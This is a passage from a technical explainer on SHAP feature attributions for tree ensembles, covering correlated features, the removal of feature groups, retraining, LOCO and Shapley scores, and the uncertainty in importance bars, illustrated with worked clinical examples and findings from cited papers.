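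Their example is a tree with two yes/no features. With the features relabelled and the predictions rescaled to match the risk scores used here, it predicts 60 for anyone with a fever, 80 for patients with only a cough and 0 for patients with neither. All four combinations are equally common, so the base value is 50.

For a patient with both symptoms, the fever alone guarantees a score of 60, so the cough makes no difference. If only the cough is known, the expected score is (60 + 80)/2 = 70. Cough gets +20 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, or +10 on average. Fever gets +10 if it comes first and −10 if it comes second, or 0 on average.

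*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such mismatches occur for yes/no functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to models that predict quantities. The main defence of SHAP is that relevance and attribution are two different measures of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that a value of 0 for a crucial feature would mislead people, whatever the value means technically.

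The two sides are closer than the titles of these papers suggest. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to SHAP's use of the expected prediction as the value of a set of known features, not to Shapley's rule for dividing credit. The critics would instead base the value on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. If a set scored 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, Fever would get all the credit in this example. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), which supports using cooperative games to explain models, also treats the choice of value as more important than the choice of rule.

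I think critics are right that people misread a SHAP value of 0, and defenders are right about what it means. SHAP values explain why this patient scores 10 points above the average, not what would happen if the patient had no fever. Without the fever, the score would rise from 60 to 80, so it is a mistake to read the 0 as "fever had no effect on this score."

The objection has less force against a global plot. Over all four kinds of patient, Fever's SHAP values are 0, +20, 0 and −20, so its bar is 10. Cough's bar is 20. Every combination of symptoms occurs in the data, so by the theorem on the extended support, no feature the model depends on, including Fever, can have a bar of 0. The length of the bar still doesn't measure relevance in the critics' sense.

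### Uncertainty from the rows in the plot

A bar is the mean of a feature's absolute SHAP values over a sample of rows. For a fixed model and fixed background data, its standard error is the standard deviation of those absolute values divided by the square root of the number of rows.

This error is larger for features with rare, large effects. In the earlier example, the blood test added 50 points for 1% of patients, and its bar of 0.99 was almost the same as cough's. With 1,000 rows, the standard error for the blood test is about 0.15, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.3, while cough's bar hardly varies. With only 100 rows, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no patient with the abnormal test, in which case its bar is 0.5. An analyst who explains only a few hundred rows to save time can miss such a feature.

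Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, give confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value of the true relation between the features and the outcome, which no fitted model matches exactly. Their intervals therefore account for error in the model as well as sampling error.

Using the fitted model in place of the true relation biases the bar. If a feature has no real effect but the fitted model gives it SHAP values of +0.2 for half the patients and −0.2 for the other half, the errors cancel in an ordinary average, but the absolute values give a bar of 0.2. Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the model's predictions. Because the absolute value has a sharp corner at 0, where the usual statistical theory does not apply, they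 also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches the true shape as the amount of data grows.

The method assumes that mixing one person's values with another's gives a combination that could occur in the population, which is false for one-hot and duplicated columns. The intervals are therefore unavailable for many of the datasets where the bars are hardest to trust. They also describe the population, so they do not help someone checking what a particular forest does.

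### Uncertainty from the software and from retraining

Some ways of calculating SHAP values give different results on each run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions of the same models several times with KernelSHAP and a related sampling method, drawing 100 new background rows each time. They used four datasets and five types of model, including random forests and XGBoost. The SHAP values moved little, but many were so close together that small changes reordered them. For a neural network on a large credit dataset, the top feature for an applicant differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons.

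These figures probably overstate the problem for global plots of tree ensembles. They concern single predictions, and averaging over thousands of rows cancels much of the variation. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same values every time, and the interventional version varies only with the background rows. An analyst can test the effect of those rows by drawing a second background sample and checking whether the order of the bars changes.

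Stable SHAP values can still be inaccurate, however. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background rows with a few cluster averages, which made the results much more repeatable. But on the credit data, the cluster averages gave values 3 to 8 times as far from those calculated with the full background data as random samples did.

The other source of variation is retraining, which in the same experiments generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. The variation can be large when features are correlated. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* compares the SHAP rankings from repeated training runs on a breast cancer dataset, where features such as the radius, perimeter and area of a tumour measure nearly the same thing. The score for agreement between runs was 0.376 when analysts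 explained the single best XGBoost model each time, and 0.925 when they trained 200 models with different settings, kept up to 30 that were accurate and used different features, and averaged their SHAP values row by row. Averaging models that differed only in their random seed did nearly as well.

Adding more trees to one boosted model concentrated importance further on one of several correlated features. If the first tree splits on radius, it removes part of the signal that radius shares with perimeter, but radius still fits the remaining errors slightly better, so later trees tend to choose it again. In simulations with five equally important, correlated features, the leading feature's share of their total importance kept growing with the number of trees. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the methods tested.

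#### One averaged model or many averaged explanations

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue for averaging models' predictions and explaining the combined model, instead of averaging the models' separate importance scores. They studied accuracy-based measures, such as the rise in error after deleting a feature and retraining. Averaging the scores reduces their random scatter, but each score still carries the bias of a relatively inaccurate model. A combined model is more accurate. For squared error, they show that the combined model's importance error is about $\rho+(1-\rho)/B$ times that of the averaged scores, where $B$ is the number of models and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outputs. With 10 models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55.

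They tested this by predicting body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Ten boosted models explained 54% of the variation on average, and their combination explained 62%. Two proteins linked to insulin had clear importance in the combined model, but their averaged scores were barely distinguishable from 0. In their simulations, the advantage also held for SAGE, but it almost disappeared for a measure that replaces a feature's values with plausible ones without retraining the model.

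For SHAP values, this kind of advice largely agrees with the recommendation in *First-Mover Bias*, although *First-Mover Bias* presents its results as a challenge to it. Averaging several models' SHAP values row by row gives the same result as explaining the average of the models, as long as the background data are the same and the software explains the output that the analyst averages. The 15,000-tree model that did so badly was a single boosted sequence, in which each tree depends on the ones before it, rather than an average of models.

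Averaging the finished bars is different because the SHAP values have already lost their signs. Suppose two forests trained on different samples have both picked up noise from the registration number. For one patient, the first forest gives it a value of +1 and the second −1. The combined model gives it 0, so the noise cancels. Averaging the bars instead counts both values as 1, so the noise still contributes 1 for that patient.

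Either way, the averaged result describes a collection of models. A researcher studying a disease will usually want that, because whether any one model relies more on radius or perimeter is partly luck. A hospital that uses only one of those models still needs that model's SHAP values.

### What a checker may state from one plot

A single interventional SHAP plot can support a claim such as "Over these 5,000 patients, compared with these 500 background patients, body temperature moved this model's score by 12 points on average, more than any other column." This claim specifies the model, the rows and the size of the effect, but does not cover accuracy.

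A bar above 0 also shows that the fitted model's output changes with the feature for some combinations of the features' values, because otherwise every interventional SHAP value of that feature would be 0. But as with pulse in the hospital example, those combinations may be ones that no patient has. To rule that out, the checker can compare the model's outputs for pairs of real patients who differ in that feature and little else.

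A short bar supports only the claim that the feature moved the score little on average in these rows. Saying that the model ignores the feature requires more evidence, either from checking whether any tree splits on it or from the calculation on shuffled data. When two bars are similar in length, the checker shouldn't say which feature matters more unless the order holds with a new sample of rows and new background data. If the claim is about the disease rather than this model, the order should also hold after retraining.

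All of this assumes that nobody designed the model to deceive the person checking it, but developers can deliberately build models that mislead explanations of this kind.

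## Why attributions move when a group of inputs is removed

An analyst may test how much a model relies on its laboratory values by removing them and looking at the SHAP plot again. The bars for the remaining features often change, and a feature that used to raise the score may start to lower it. These changes depend on how much the remaining inputs overlap with the removed ones, how the trees choose their splits, and which of three different operations "removing" refers to.

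### Hiding, masking and retraining

Hiding a group means leaving its bars out of the plot. The model, its predictions and the other SHAP values stay the same, so the remaining bars describe a model that still uses the hidden columns. If the only aim is a tidier plot, it is better to add up the group's SHAP values in each row and show the group as one bar. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, call this feature packing and recommend it over deleting similar columns and rebuilding the model, which takes time and can reduce accuracy.

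Masking a group keeps the fitted model and averages its output over the group's values, so the group can no longer influence any prediction. Retraining without the group deletes its columns and fits a new model to the remaining inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies explanation methods by how they remove features. SHAP averages features out of one model, while other methods train separate models.

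The 100 patients with correlated symptoms show the difference. Of these, 40 have a fever and a cough, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 only a cough. The model predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and under interventional SHAP both bars are 20. Now the analyst removes Cough:

| What the analyst does | Score of a patient with a fever | Bar for Fever |
|---|---|---|
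| Hides Cough | 80 with a cough, 0 without | 20 |
| Masks Cough | 40 | 20 |
| Retrains without Cough | 64 | 32 |

Masking gives 40 because half of all patients have a cough. The new model predicts 64 because 80% of patients with a fever also have a cough. It has learned to use fever as a sign of a cough, so the bar for Fever grows by 60%, although the patients are the same.

Masking is the right way to measure how much this particular model depends on the group, but it runs the model on unrealistic patients, as interventional SHAP does. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained random forests on 200 simulated points with two features correlated at 0.9, where the outcome depended only on the first. The forests learned this near the data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree used an average from one of the two ends of the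 data, so the predictions also changed with the second feature. Shuffling a feature moves many rows into those corners, which makes an irrelevant feature look important. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, attribute the flaws of permutation methods to the same extrapolation errors and propose restricted versions that reduce or avoid them.

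An analyst can also mask a group conditionally, by filling in its values based on the remaining features. For a patient with a fever, this gives 64, the same as the retrained model. The two match exactly whenever the original model predicts the true average outcome for every kind of patient, because averaging those predictions over the missing group gives the best possible prediction without the group. Real models are imperfect, so a retrained ensemble will differ somewhat from this ideal.

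### Two correlated inputs

A linear model shows where the shift comes from. Suppose a patient's outcome is

$$y=x_1+2x_2+\varepsilon$$

where $x_1$ is pulse, $x_2$ is temperature and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Pulse and temperature are normally distributed and standardised, meaning rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $r$. A large tree ensemble with plenty of data would come close to predicting $x_1+2x_2$.

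Since the model is linear and both features have a mean of 0, their interventional SHAP values are $x_1$ and $2x_2$. A standardised normal variable has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. The bars are therefore 0.80 for pulse and 1.60 for temperature, whatever the correlation between the two features.

Now the analyst deletes temperature and retrains. The best guess of a patient's temperature from their pulse is $rx_1$, so the best prediction becomes

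$$E[y\mid x_1]=x_1+2rx_1=(1+2r)\,x_1$$

Pulse keeps its own effect and takes on the part of temperature's effect that it can predict. The new model loses the rest. That part of temperature has variance $1-r^2$, so the loss is $4(1-r^2)$ out of a total signal variance of $5+4r$, where the signal is the predictable part of the outcome. Depending on $r$, the bar for pulse can go in different directions:

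| Correlation | Coefficient of pulse | Bar for pulse | Signal variance that survives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 → 2.6 | 0.80 → 2.07 | 82% | Rise |
| 0 | 1 → 1 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 20% | No change |
| −0.25 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.80 → 0.40 | 6% | Fall |
| −0.8 | 1 → −0.6 | 0.80 → 0.48 | 20% | Reversal |

When the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, deleting the one with the longer bar, which is twice the length of the other, leaves 82% of the signal. When their correlation is 0, the same deletion removes 80% of the signal, and the remaining bar does not move. A large movement in the remaining bars is therefore evidence that those inputs overlap with the deleted group, but it reveals little about how much accuracy was lost.

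The error depends heavily on how temperature is removed. With a correlation of 0.8, retraining without temperature adds 1.44 to the mean squared error. Masking temperature in the old model adds 4, because the coefficient on pulse stays at 1 instead of adjusting for the missing input. Shuffling temperature adds 8, since each patient gets somebody else's value. Predicting the average for everyone would add 8.2. A new model would keep most of the accuracy without temperature, but an analyst who only shuffled might conclude that the model is almost useless without it.

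Conditional SHAP shifts less in this example because it shares credit between correlated inputs before the deletion. With a correlation of 0.8, its bars in the full model are 1.20 for pulse and 1.46 for temperature. The deletion therefore raises the bar for pulse from 1.20 to 2.07, instead of from 0.80 to 2.07.

#### Opposite effects

In general, the coefficient of the remaining feature changes from $b_1$ to $b_1+rb_2$, where $b_2$ is the coefficient of the deleted one. The sign of $rb_2$ determines the direction of the change, so even a positive correlation can shrink or reverse the remaining feature's effect if the two effects are opposite. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of age-related diseases, where age raises the risk, medication lowers it, and older patients are likely to take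 more medication. Suppose the coefficients are 2 for age and −1 for medication, and the correlation is 0.8. Without age, the coefficient of medication becomes −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, and the model gives higher risk scores to patients who take more of it. A later section explains the causal reasons why this should not be read as harm from the medication.

Two correlated features with opposing effects can also both have long bars, even though their contributions nearly cancel. With coefficients of 2 and −2 and a correlation of 0.95, each bar is 1.60, but together the features move a prediction by only 0.50 on average. If the analyst deletes the second feature and refits the model, the first feature's coefficient falls to 0.1 and its bar to 0.08. Bosschieter and colleagues produced the same pattern in a simulation with a million rows, where the outcome depended on which of two highly correlated features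 was larger. The bar for the pair was shorter than either feature's own bar.

*Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025) reports a real case in a model of the electronic properties of materials. Two highly correlated inputs had very high SHAP scores, but neither was crucial for accuracy, because their effects on the predictions offset each other. The paper concludes that such inputs inflate each other's scores and that analysts must remove them first to get a true picture. But the high scores are accurate for the model that contains both inputs, since it does add one large number and subtract another. They are misleading only when used to judge which inputs are needed for accurate predictions.

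#### Several proxies

A deleted feature's credit can move to several others. Suppose the outcome also includes breathing rate, with a coefficient of 1. In this example breathing rate, like pulse, has a correlation of 0.8 with temperature, and it is related to pulse only through temperature. When temperature is removed, the coefficients of pulse and breathing rate both rise from 1 to 1.98, and their bars rise from 0.80 to 1.58. Together they predict temperature better than either does alone, so 94% of the signal remains.

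A remaining feature gains or loses credit only if it helps to predict the deleted group once the other remaining features are known. In the ideal linear model, a third measure would gain nothing if it only repeated the information about temperature that pulse and breathing rate already provide. A tree ensemble might still give it some credit because of how trees are grown.

### Inputs that only work together

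Bars can move even when inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose two independent inputs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. One input alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. The input added first therefore gets no credit, and the one added second gets the whole +1 or −1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a SHAP value of +0.5 or −0.5, so each bar is 0.5.

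If the analyst deletes one input, the other can no longer predict anything. The retrained model predicts 0 for everyone, and the remaining input's bar falls from 0.5 to 0. Because the two inputs are independent, a correlation matrix would not have revealed this, and masking here gives the same answer as retraining.

Most interactions are milder. If the outcome is $x_1+x_1x_2$, with the same two inputs, the bar for $x_1$ is 1 both before and after $x_2$ is removed. Before the removal, the SHAP value of $x_1$ has size 1.5 in half of the rows and 0.5 in the other half. In the new model it has size 1 in every row, so the beeswarm plot would show the spread in sizes disappear.

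Trees also have trouble finding a pure interaction. They choose one split at a time, and a first split on either input doesn't reduce the error. They find the interaction only if chance differences in the training rows, or splits on other features, lead them to split on one of the two inputs. The second split then accounts for the entire reduction in error. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes a pair of this kind in which one feature was always slightly more useful on its own. The trees always chose it first, so it got the lower importance score.

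### How trees share credit among near-duplicates

The linear model has one best set of coefficients, which anyone will find by fitting it to enough data. Trees add an element of chance because the greedy algorithm that builds them chooses one split at a time and never revises it.

In the example with pulse and temperature, suppose again that the correlation is 0.8. A first split on temperature at its mean gives leaf values of +2.23 and −2.23 and reduces the error by 4.99. A first split on pulse gives leaf values of +2.07 and −2.07 and reduces the error by 4.30. Temperature has twice the coefficient of pulse, but splitting on it first reduces the error by only 16% more. If the analyst removes temperature, the tree can split on pulse first and reduce the error almost as much. With a higher correlation, the two error reductions would be almost equal, and chance could decide which input the tree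 splits on first.

The same thing happens when one of the two features has no effect of its own. A pulse reading that predicted the outcome only because it tracked temperature would still be nearly as good to split on. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) explains that correlated features produce similar one-split trees and so compete for splits. This competition can distort importance rankings. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) averaged the gain-type importance scores of random forests over 1,000 simulated runs. The features with real effects ranked highest when all the features were independent or equally correlated, but noise features ranked highest when the correlations were uneven.

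#### Boosting

According to XGBoost's documentation, if two columns, A and B, contain the same values, a random forest will choose A in about half of its trees and B in the other half, because the trees are independent. This splits the importance between them. It says that in boosting, later trees do not return to a relation that earlier trees have learned, so all the importance ends up on one of the two columns. It also warns that real cases are not always that simple.

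Each boosted tree corrects only a fraction of the error, so many later trees return to the same signal and can split on either A or B. If the two features are identical and the software breaks ties by column order, every such split uses A, the earlier column, and B's SHAP bar is zero. If it breaks ties at random, the credit is spread across both. If A and B are similar but each has its own effect, boosting will eventually use both, because using only one leaves error that only the other can reduce.

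Measurements also show concentration, but much less than "all on one column". In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derived a formula for how often boosted trees split on the feature that the first tree chose, compared with the features correlated with it. For a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3. They then trained XGBoost models with 100 trees on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features. At that correlation, the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 2.5 for trees of depth 10. These ratios compare split counts, which follow SHAP values only roughly.

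*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, by the same three researchers, reports how unequal SHAP bars were within groups of five equally important features. In a single very large boosted model, the standard deviation of the bars was 17% of their mean when the features were independent and 28% when their correlation was 0.95. Averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models kept this ratio between 15% and 18%. On a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that two models trained with different random seeds ranked a pair of correlated features in opposite orders 48% of the time.

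A boosting algorithm can also be designed to split credit between features. The explainable boosting machine that Bosschieter and colleagues used adds up separate curves for the features and trains them in turn, so each feature is regularly used to fit the remaining error. When they added an exact copy of a feature, the model split the signal equally between the feature and its copy.

#### Forests and column sampling

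Growing trees independently is not enough to spread credit between A and B. If A is slightly more informative than B and every split can use all the features, A will be chosen over B nearly everywhere in every tree. Column sampling allows B to be chosen more often by limiting each split to a random subset of the features.

Suppose there are 10 features, A gives the best split and B the second best, and each split is chosen from 3 features picked at random. The probability that A is among the 3 is 30%, and the split then uses A. The probability that B is among them without A is 23%, and the split then uses B. Of the splits that use either feature, 56% use A and 44% use B. If each split is chosen from 5 features, the shares are 64% and 36%, and if it is chosen from all 10, every split uses A.

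By default, scikit-learn's random forest considers only the square root of the number of features at each split when it classifies, but all of them when it predicts quantities. XGBoost also considers all of them unless the analyst turns on column sampling. Two analysts who both report using a random forest may therefore have quite different SHAP bars for the same near-duplicate features.

*Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales* (2026) reports the reverse of the usual contrast between forests and boosted trees. It uses inputs such as the masses of the central black hole and the surrounding dark matter halo to predict whether star formation has stopped in regions of simulated galaxies. These inputs are highly correlated, and the forests considered all of them at every split. For small satellite galaxies, halo mass received 92% of the importance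 and black hole mass 5% in the forests, compared with 63% and 34% in XGBoost. The forest scores measure error reduction and the XGBoost scores count splits, so they are not fully comparable, but the paper reports that using error reduction for both made no significant difference. Its explanation is that once the early boosted trees have used the dominant feature, correlated features with slightly different information can explain the remaining errors better.

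When a forest samples columns and a boosted model doesn't, the boosted model tends to concentrate attribution on fewer near-duplicate inputs, while the forest spreads it among them. An analyst should check the column-sampling settings before relying on this pattern.

### What happens when a proxy takes over the splits

How much an input's bar grows after another input is deleted depends on how the first model happened to split the credit between them. Suppose again that A and B are near-duplicates with a total effect of 10 points, always in the same direction. If the analyst deletes A, B's bar will be about 10 in any well-trained model. In a forest that had split the credit 56 to 44, B's bar rises from 4.4 to 10. In a model that had used only A, it rises from 0 to 10. If the analyst instead deletes B from the model that used only A and retrains, the bars don't change. All three comparisons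 use the same data, though they look like different findings about B.

The same process works in reverse when a column is added. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) calculated how much each input reduced the error of a model of motor insurance claims. Population density and an area code, which are highly collinear, had similar scores. The paper notes that adding a second collinear variable lowers the importance of the first. *Importance measures derived from random forests* describes the general pattern in forests, where members of a large correlated group score lower than members of a smaller group that is equally informative.

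Subtracting a group's SHAP values from each prediction is not a substitute for retraining the model without the group, though analysts sometimes use it as one. *REFRESH* (Sharma, Lecue and colleagues, 2023) explains why it fails for a single feature. If a model uses only feature A and ignores its copy B, subtracting A's SHAP values leaves every prediction at the base value, although a model trained on B alone would predict as well as the original.

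Sharma and colleagues tested the shortcut on data about 307,511 loan applicants with 466 features. They sorted the features into groups with correlations of about 0.7 or higher, trained an XGBoost model, and used its SHAP values to estimate how accurate a new model would be without some of the features. Then they trained the new models and compared their actual accuracy with the estimates. When they removed one feature from a group, the estimate was always too low, because the new model could use another feature from the group instead. When they removed a whole group, the estimates were close to the actual accuracy. This is what the linear example predicts, since removing a whole group leaves no good proxy for it and hardly changes the coefficients of the remaining features. The shortcut still depends on having groups that are only weakly related to one another, and Sharma and colleagues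 warn that such groups do not always exist.

Column sampling can also move the bars of features unrelated to the deleted one. In the forest with 10 features and 3 considered at each split, A or B was available at 53% of the splits. After the deletion of A, the forest has 9 features, and B is available at 33%. The trees must use other features at the remaining splits, so weaker features appear more often near the root. A small rise in the bar of an unrelated feature may come from this effect alone and is not evidence of a link with A.

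### Leaving a group out and measuring the loss

Changed bars show where the credit went. To find out what the group was worth for prediction, an analyst compares the errors of the two models. Statisticians call the result LOCO, for leave one covariate out ("covariate" is their word for a feature). Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it for a group $G$ as

$$\psi(G)=E\bigl[(\mu(X)-\mu_{-G}(X))^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-G}(X))^2\bigr]-E\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr]$$

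where $\mu$ is the best possible prediction from all the features and $\mu_{-G}$ is the best possible prediction without the group. The second form is simply the increase in the mean squared error after the deletion. In practice, the analyst estimates it by training both models and comparing them on rows that neither has seen.

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO with scores that apply Shapley's rule to a model's accuracy. These scores are related to SAGE and the Shapley effects described earlier, and unlike ordinary SHAP bars, they depend on the outcomes. LOCO measures how much a feature adds to accuracy when all the other features are present. The Shapley score averages how much the feature adds to every possible subset of the others.

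In the example with pulse and temperature, when the correlation is 0.8, pulse alone explains 6.76 units of variance and adds 0.36 to what temperature explains. The added 0.36 is its LOCO score, and its Shapley score is the average of the two numbers, 3.56. The table gives both scores for three correlations, with pulse first in each pair.

| Correlation | Signal variance | LOCO scores | Shapley scores |
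|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.36, 1.44 | 3.56, 4.64 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.00, 4.00 | 1.00, 4.00 |
| −0.25 | 4.0 | 0.94, 3.75 | 0.59, 3.41 |

The Shapley scores always add up to the signal variance. The LOCO scores generally don't, although they do in the row for a correlation of 0. With a correlation of 0.8, they leave out 6.4 of the 8.2 units, because that part of the signal is still available from one input when the other is removed. When two inputs are exact duplicates, each has a LOCO score of 0, but the pair scored as a group gets the full effect. For the product of two independent inputs, the LOCO scores add up to more than the signal variance. Removing either input destroys all of the signal, so each has a LOCO score of 1 and the two add up to 2, although the signal variance is only 1. The Shapley scores are 0.5 each.

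#### Which score misleads less

According to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), some researchers recommend Shapley scores for correlated data because these scores share redundant information among the features that carry it. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the scores do this but doubt that it solves the problem. If a feature has nine exact copies, its Shapley score is a tenth of its effect, and with enough copies they all look unimportant. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) likewise warns, in a table of cases, that a high correlation with one other variable brings the leave-one-out score close to 0, and that a high correlation with many others also brings the Shapley score close to 0.

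Sharing credit among features can also give some to a feature that has no effect. In a model with ten identical features, where nine have a coefficient of 1 and the tenth has a coefficient of 0, the features together explain 81 units of variance, and Shapley's rule gives each of the ten 8.1. (Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula for this case omits the division by the number of features, but their general formula includes it.) LOCO gives all ten features 0, including the nine that have an effect. For a model with exactly these coefficients, the interventional SHAP bar would be 0 for the tenth feature and equal for the other nine.

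Verdinelli and Wasserman also object that Shapley's rule gives weight to many models with few features, which predict badly and nobody would use, and that a Shapley score of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas a LOCO score is the increase in error from dropping the feature. They recommend normalising the LOCO score by dividing it by the variance of the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. In the example, this variance is $1-r^2$, and the normalised scores are 1 and 4, the squares of the coefficients, for every correlation between −1 and 1. In nonlinear models, correlation can still distort the normalised score. For exact duplicates, the normalised score is 0 divided by 0, which they think is fair because the data contain nothing to separate the two effects.

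The plain LOCO score is more useful to an analyst who wants to know whether a group is needed, because it measures just that. A score near 0 can mean either that the group carries no information or that the remaining features carry the same information. In *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025), deleting the feature with the highest SHAP score from a health model and retraining the model changed its accuracy of 0.73 by only about 0.01.

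Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest telling the readings apart by enlarging the group step by step. The analyst starts with one feature, adds the feature most correlated with it, retrains without both, then adds the next, and plots the loss against the size of the group. They tried this on simulated data in which the outcome depended on the product of two squared features, and three features, including those two, had correlations of 0.95 with one another. The loss from deleting one feature greatly understated its role, and grew as the features correlated with it joined the group. If the loss stays near 0 even when all the closely correlated features are gone, the group contains little information that matters for prediction.

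#### LOCO with random forests

Tree ensembles introduce a further error into these scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome that depended on one feature with a coefficient of 5 and on 20 correlated features with coefficients of −2, and estimated the normalised score with ordinary random forests. The estimates were too low, and the error grew with the correlation. The forests had flattened the effect of the main feature, so deleting it seemed to worsen predictions less than it should have. The same bias appeared in three software packages.

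The proposed remedy is to fit a linear regression first and train the forest only on what the regression leaves unexplained. That brought the estimates close to the true value in this example, where the real relation was linear. The remedy changes the model, so it can't be used to explain an existing forest. If that forest has highly correlated inputs, a small LOCO score is best read as a lower estimate of what the group contributes.

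## Running and reading a comparison with and without a group

To learn what a group of inputs contributes, an analyst can train one model with the group and another without it, then put the two SHAP plots side by side. The comparison is only useful if nothing else differs between the two models. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. List every column in the group before looking at any SHAP plot.
2. Split the rows once, and use the same training and test rows for both models.
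3. Tune both models with the same search, and repeat any feature selection for each.
4. Refit each model several times to see how much the bars move by chance.
5. Calculate both sets of SHAP values on the same test rows, with the same background rows, the same version of SHAP and the same output scale.
6. Report accuracy on the test rows beside each plot, and compare the two models' predictions for the same patients.

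### Deciding what belongs to the group

A group of laboratory values includes the test results, the columns that record whether a test took place, ratios of two results, and any severity score that uses the results. If the severity score stays in the second model's inputs, that model still has much of the laboratory information, and the comparison understates what the group contributes. For a categorical variable, the group is all of its indicator columns.

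Columns outside the group should keep the same encoding in both models. Hwang and colleagues shifted the apparent importance of a sensitive feature without retraining the model, by changing how they represented the inputs to the explainer.

Choosing the group after seeing the plot weakens the test. *Prognostic value of stress hyperglycemia ratio, hemoglobin glycation index, and glycemic variability* reports a boosted model trained to predict a heart-rhythm disorder after surgery. Three variables had bars close to 0, and the AUROC stayed at 0.74 when the model was retrained without them. Deleting such variables is a reasonable way to simplify a model, but it is a weak test of whether the model needs any particular kind of information, because they were picked as the least likely to matter. If the group with the longest bars is picked instead, it may look strong partly by chance, and an accuracy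 loss measured on the same rows will then be too large.

### Keeping everything else equal

In *An explainable machine learning approach to predicting carbapenem resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a study of antibiotic-resistant infections, the researchers refitted XGBoost on progressively smaller sets of inputs. They used the same cross-validation splits each time and kept all of a patient's records on one side of each split. The AUROC was 0.977 with all 56 inputs, 0.967 without three columns on the duration of antibiotic treatment, and 0.956 without another three on the duration of device use. Because the rows never changed, these small differences are easier to attribute to the inputs.

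Tuning a model only on the full set of inputs can exaggerate the loss in performance when a group is removed, because the settings may suit the full set better than the smaller ones. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* tuned XGBoost this way, then removed one category of inputs at a time from the final model. An analyst can avoid this problem by fixing the settings in advance for both models or by tuning each one separately. Sharma and colleagues kept one set of settings because changing them made a negligible difference in their experiments, but they warn that removing many features may require new tuning.

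Feature selection can distort the result even more. Suppose the columns for ear and forehead temperature are identical, and a selection step keeps the ear column and drops the other. If the analyst then deletes ear temperature and retrains, the model has no temperature input and its accuracy falls sharply. If the analyst instead repeats the selection after deleting ear temperature, forehead temperature takes its place and the model loses no accuracy. *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis* used the better order, repeating the selection, training, tuning and validation after each exclusion.

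The analyst should compute SHAP values for both models using the same background rows, leaving out the group's columns for the model trained without them. If only one model is given background data, the SHAP library by default computes interventional values for that model and path-dependent values for the other.

#### Log-odds bars shrink on their own

In a boosted classifier, the bars for the remaining features can shrink even if those features are unrelated to the deleted group. Suppose having a fever adds 2 to a patient's log-odds of admission and not having one subtracts 2, while being over 65 adds 1 and being younger subtracts 1. The two features are unrelated, half of the patients have a fever, and half are over 65. The bar for age is 1.

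Without the fever column, the new model can't distinguish older patients with log-odds of 3 (a probability of 95%) from those with log-odds of −1 (27%). It predicts their average probability, 61%, which is a log-odds of 0.45. The bar for age falls from 1 to 0.45, although age has the same relation to admission as before. On the probability scale, the exact bar for age is 11 percentage points in both models. An analyst who works in log-odds should therefore expect some shrinkage across the remaining bars after removing an informative group.

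### How much bars move by chance

Since the bars vary between training runs, one pair of plots can mislead. Suppose five fits of the full model give pulse bars of 0.70, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.85, and five fits without the laboratory values give 0.95, 0.85, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80. The averages are 0.80 and 0.90, so the pulse bar seems to grow by 0.10. But the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so the evidence for growth is fairly weak. An analyst who had trained each model only once might have got 0.90 and 0.85, and concluded that the bar shrank.

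Using the same seed for both models doesn't pair their runs if the software samples columns, because the same random numbers select different features when the number of columns changes. If a boosted model samples neither rows nor columns, changing the seed may have no effect. In that case, the analyst can refit both models on several resamples of the training rows, using the same resamples for each.

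### Percentages and ranks

Many charts express each bar as a percentage of the total length of all the bars. These percentages change when a group disappears, even if no other bar does. Take a model that adds up the effects of three unrelated features:

| Feature | Bar before | Share before | Bar after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
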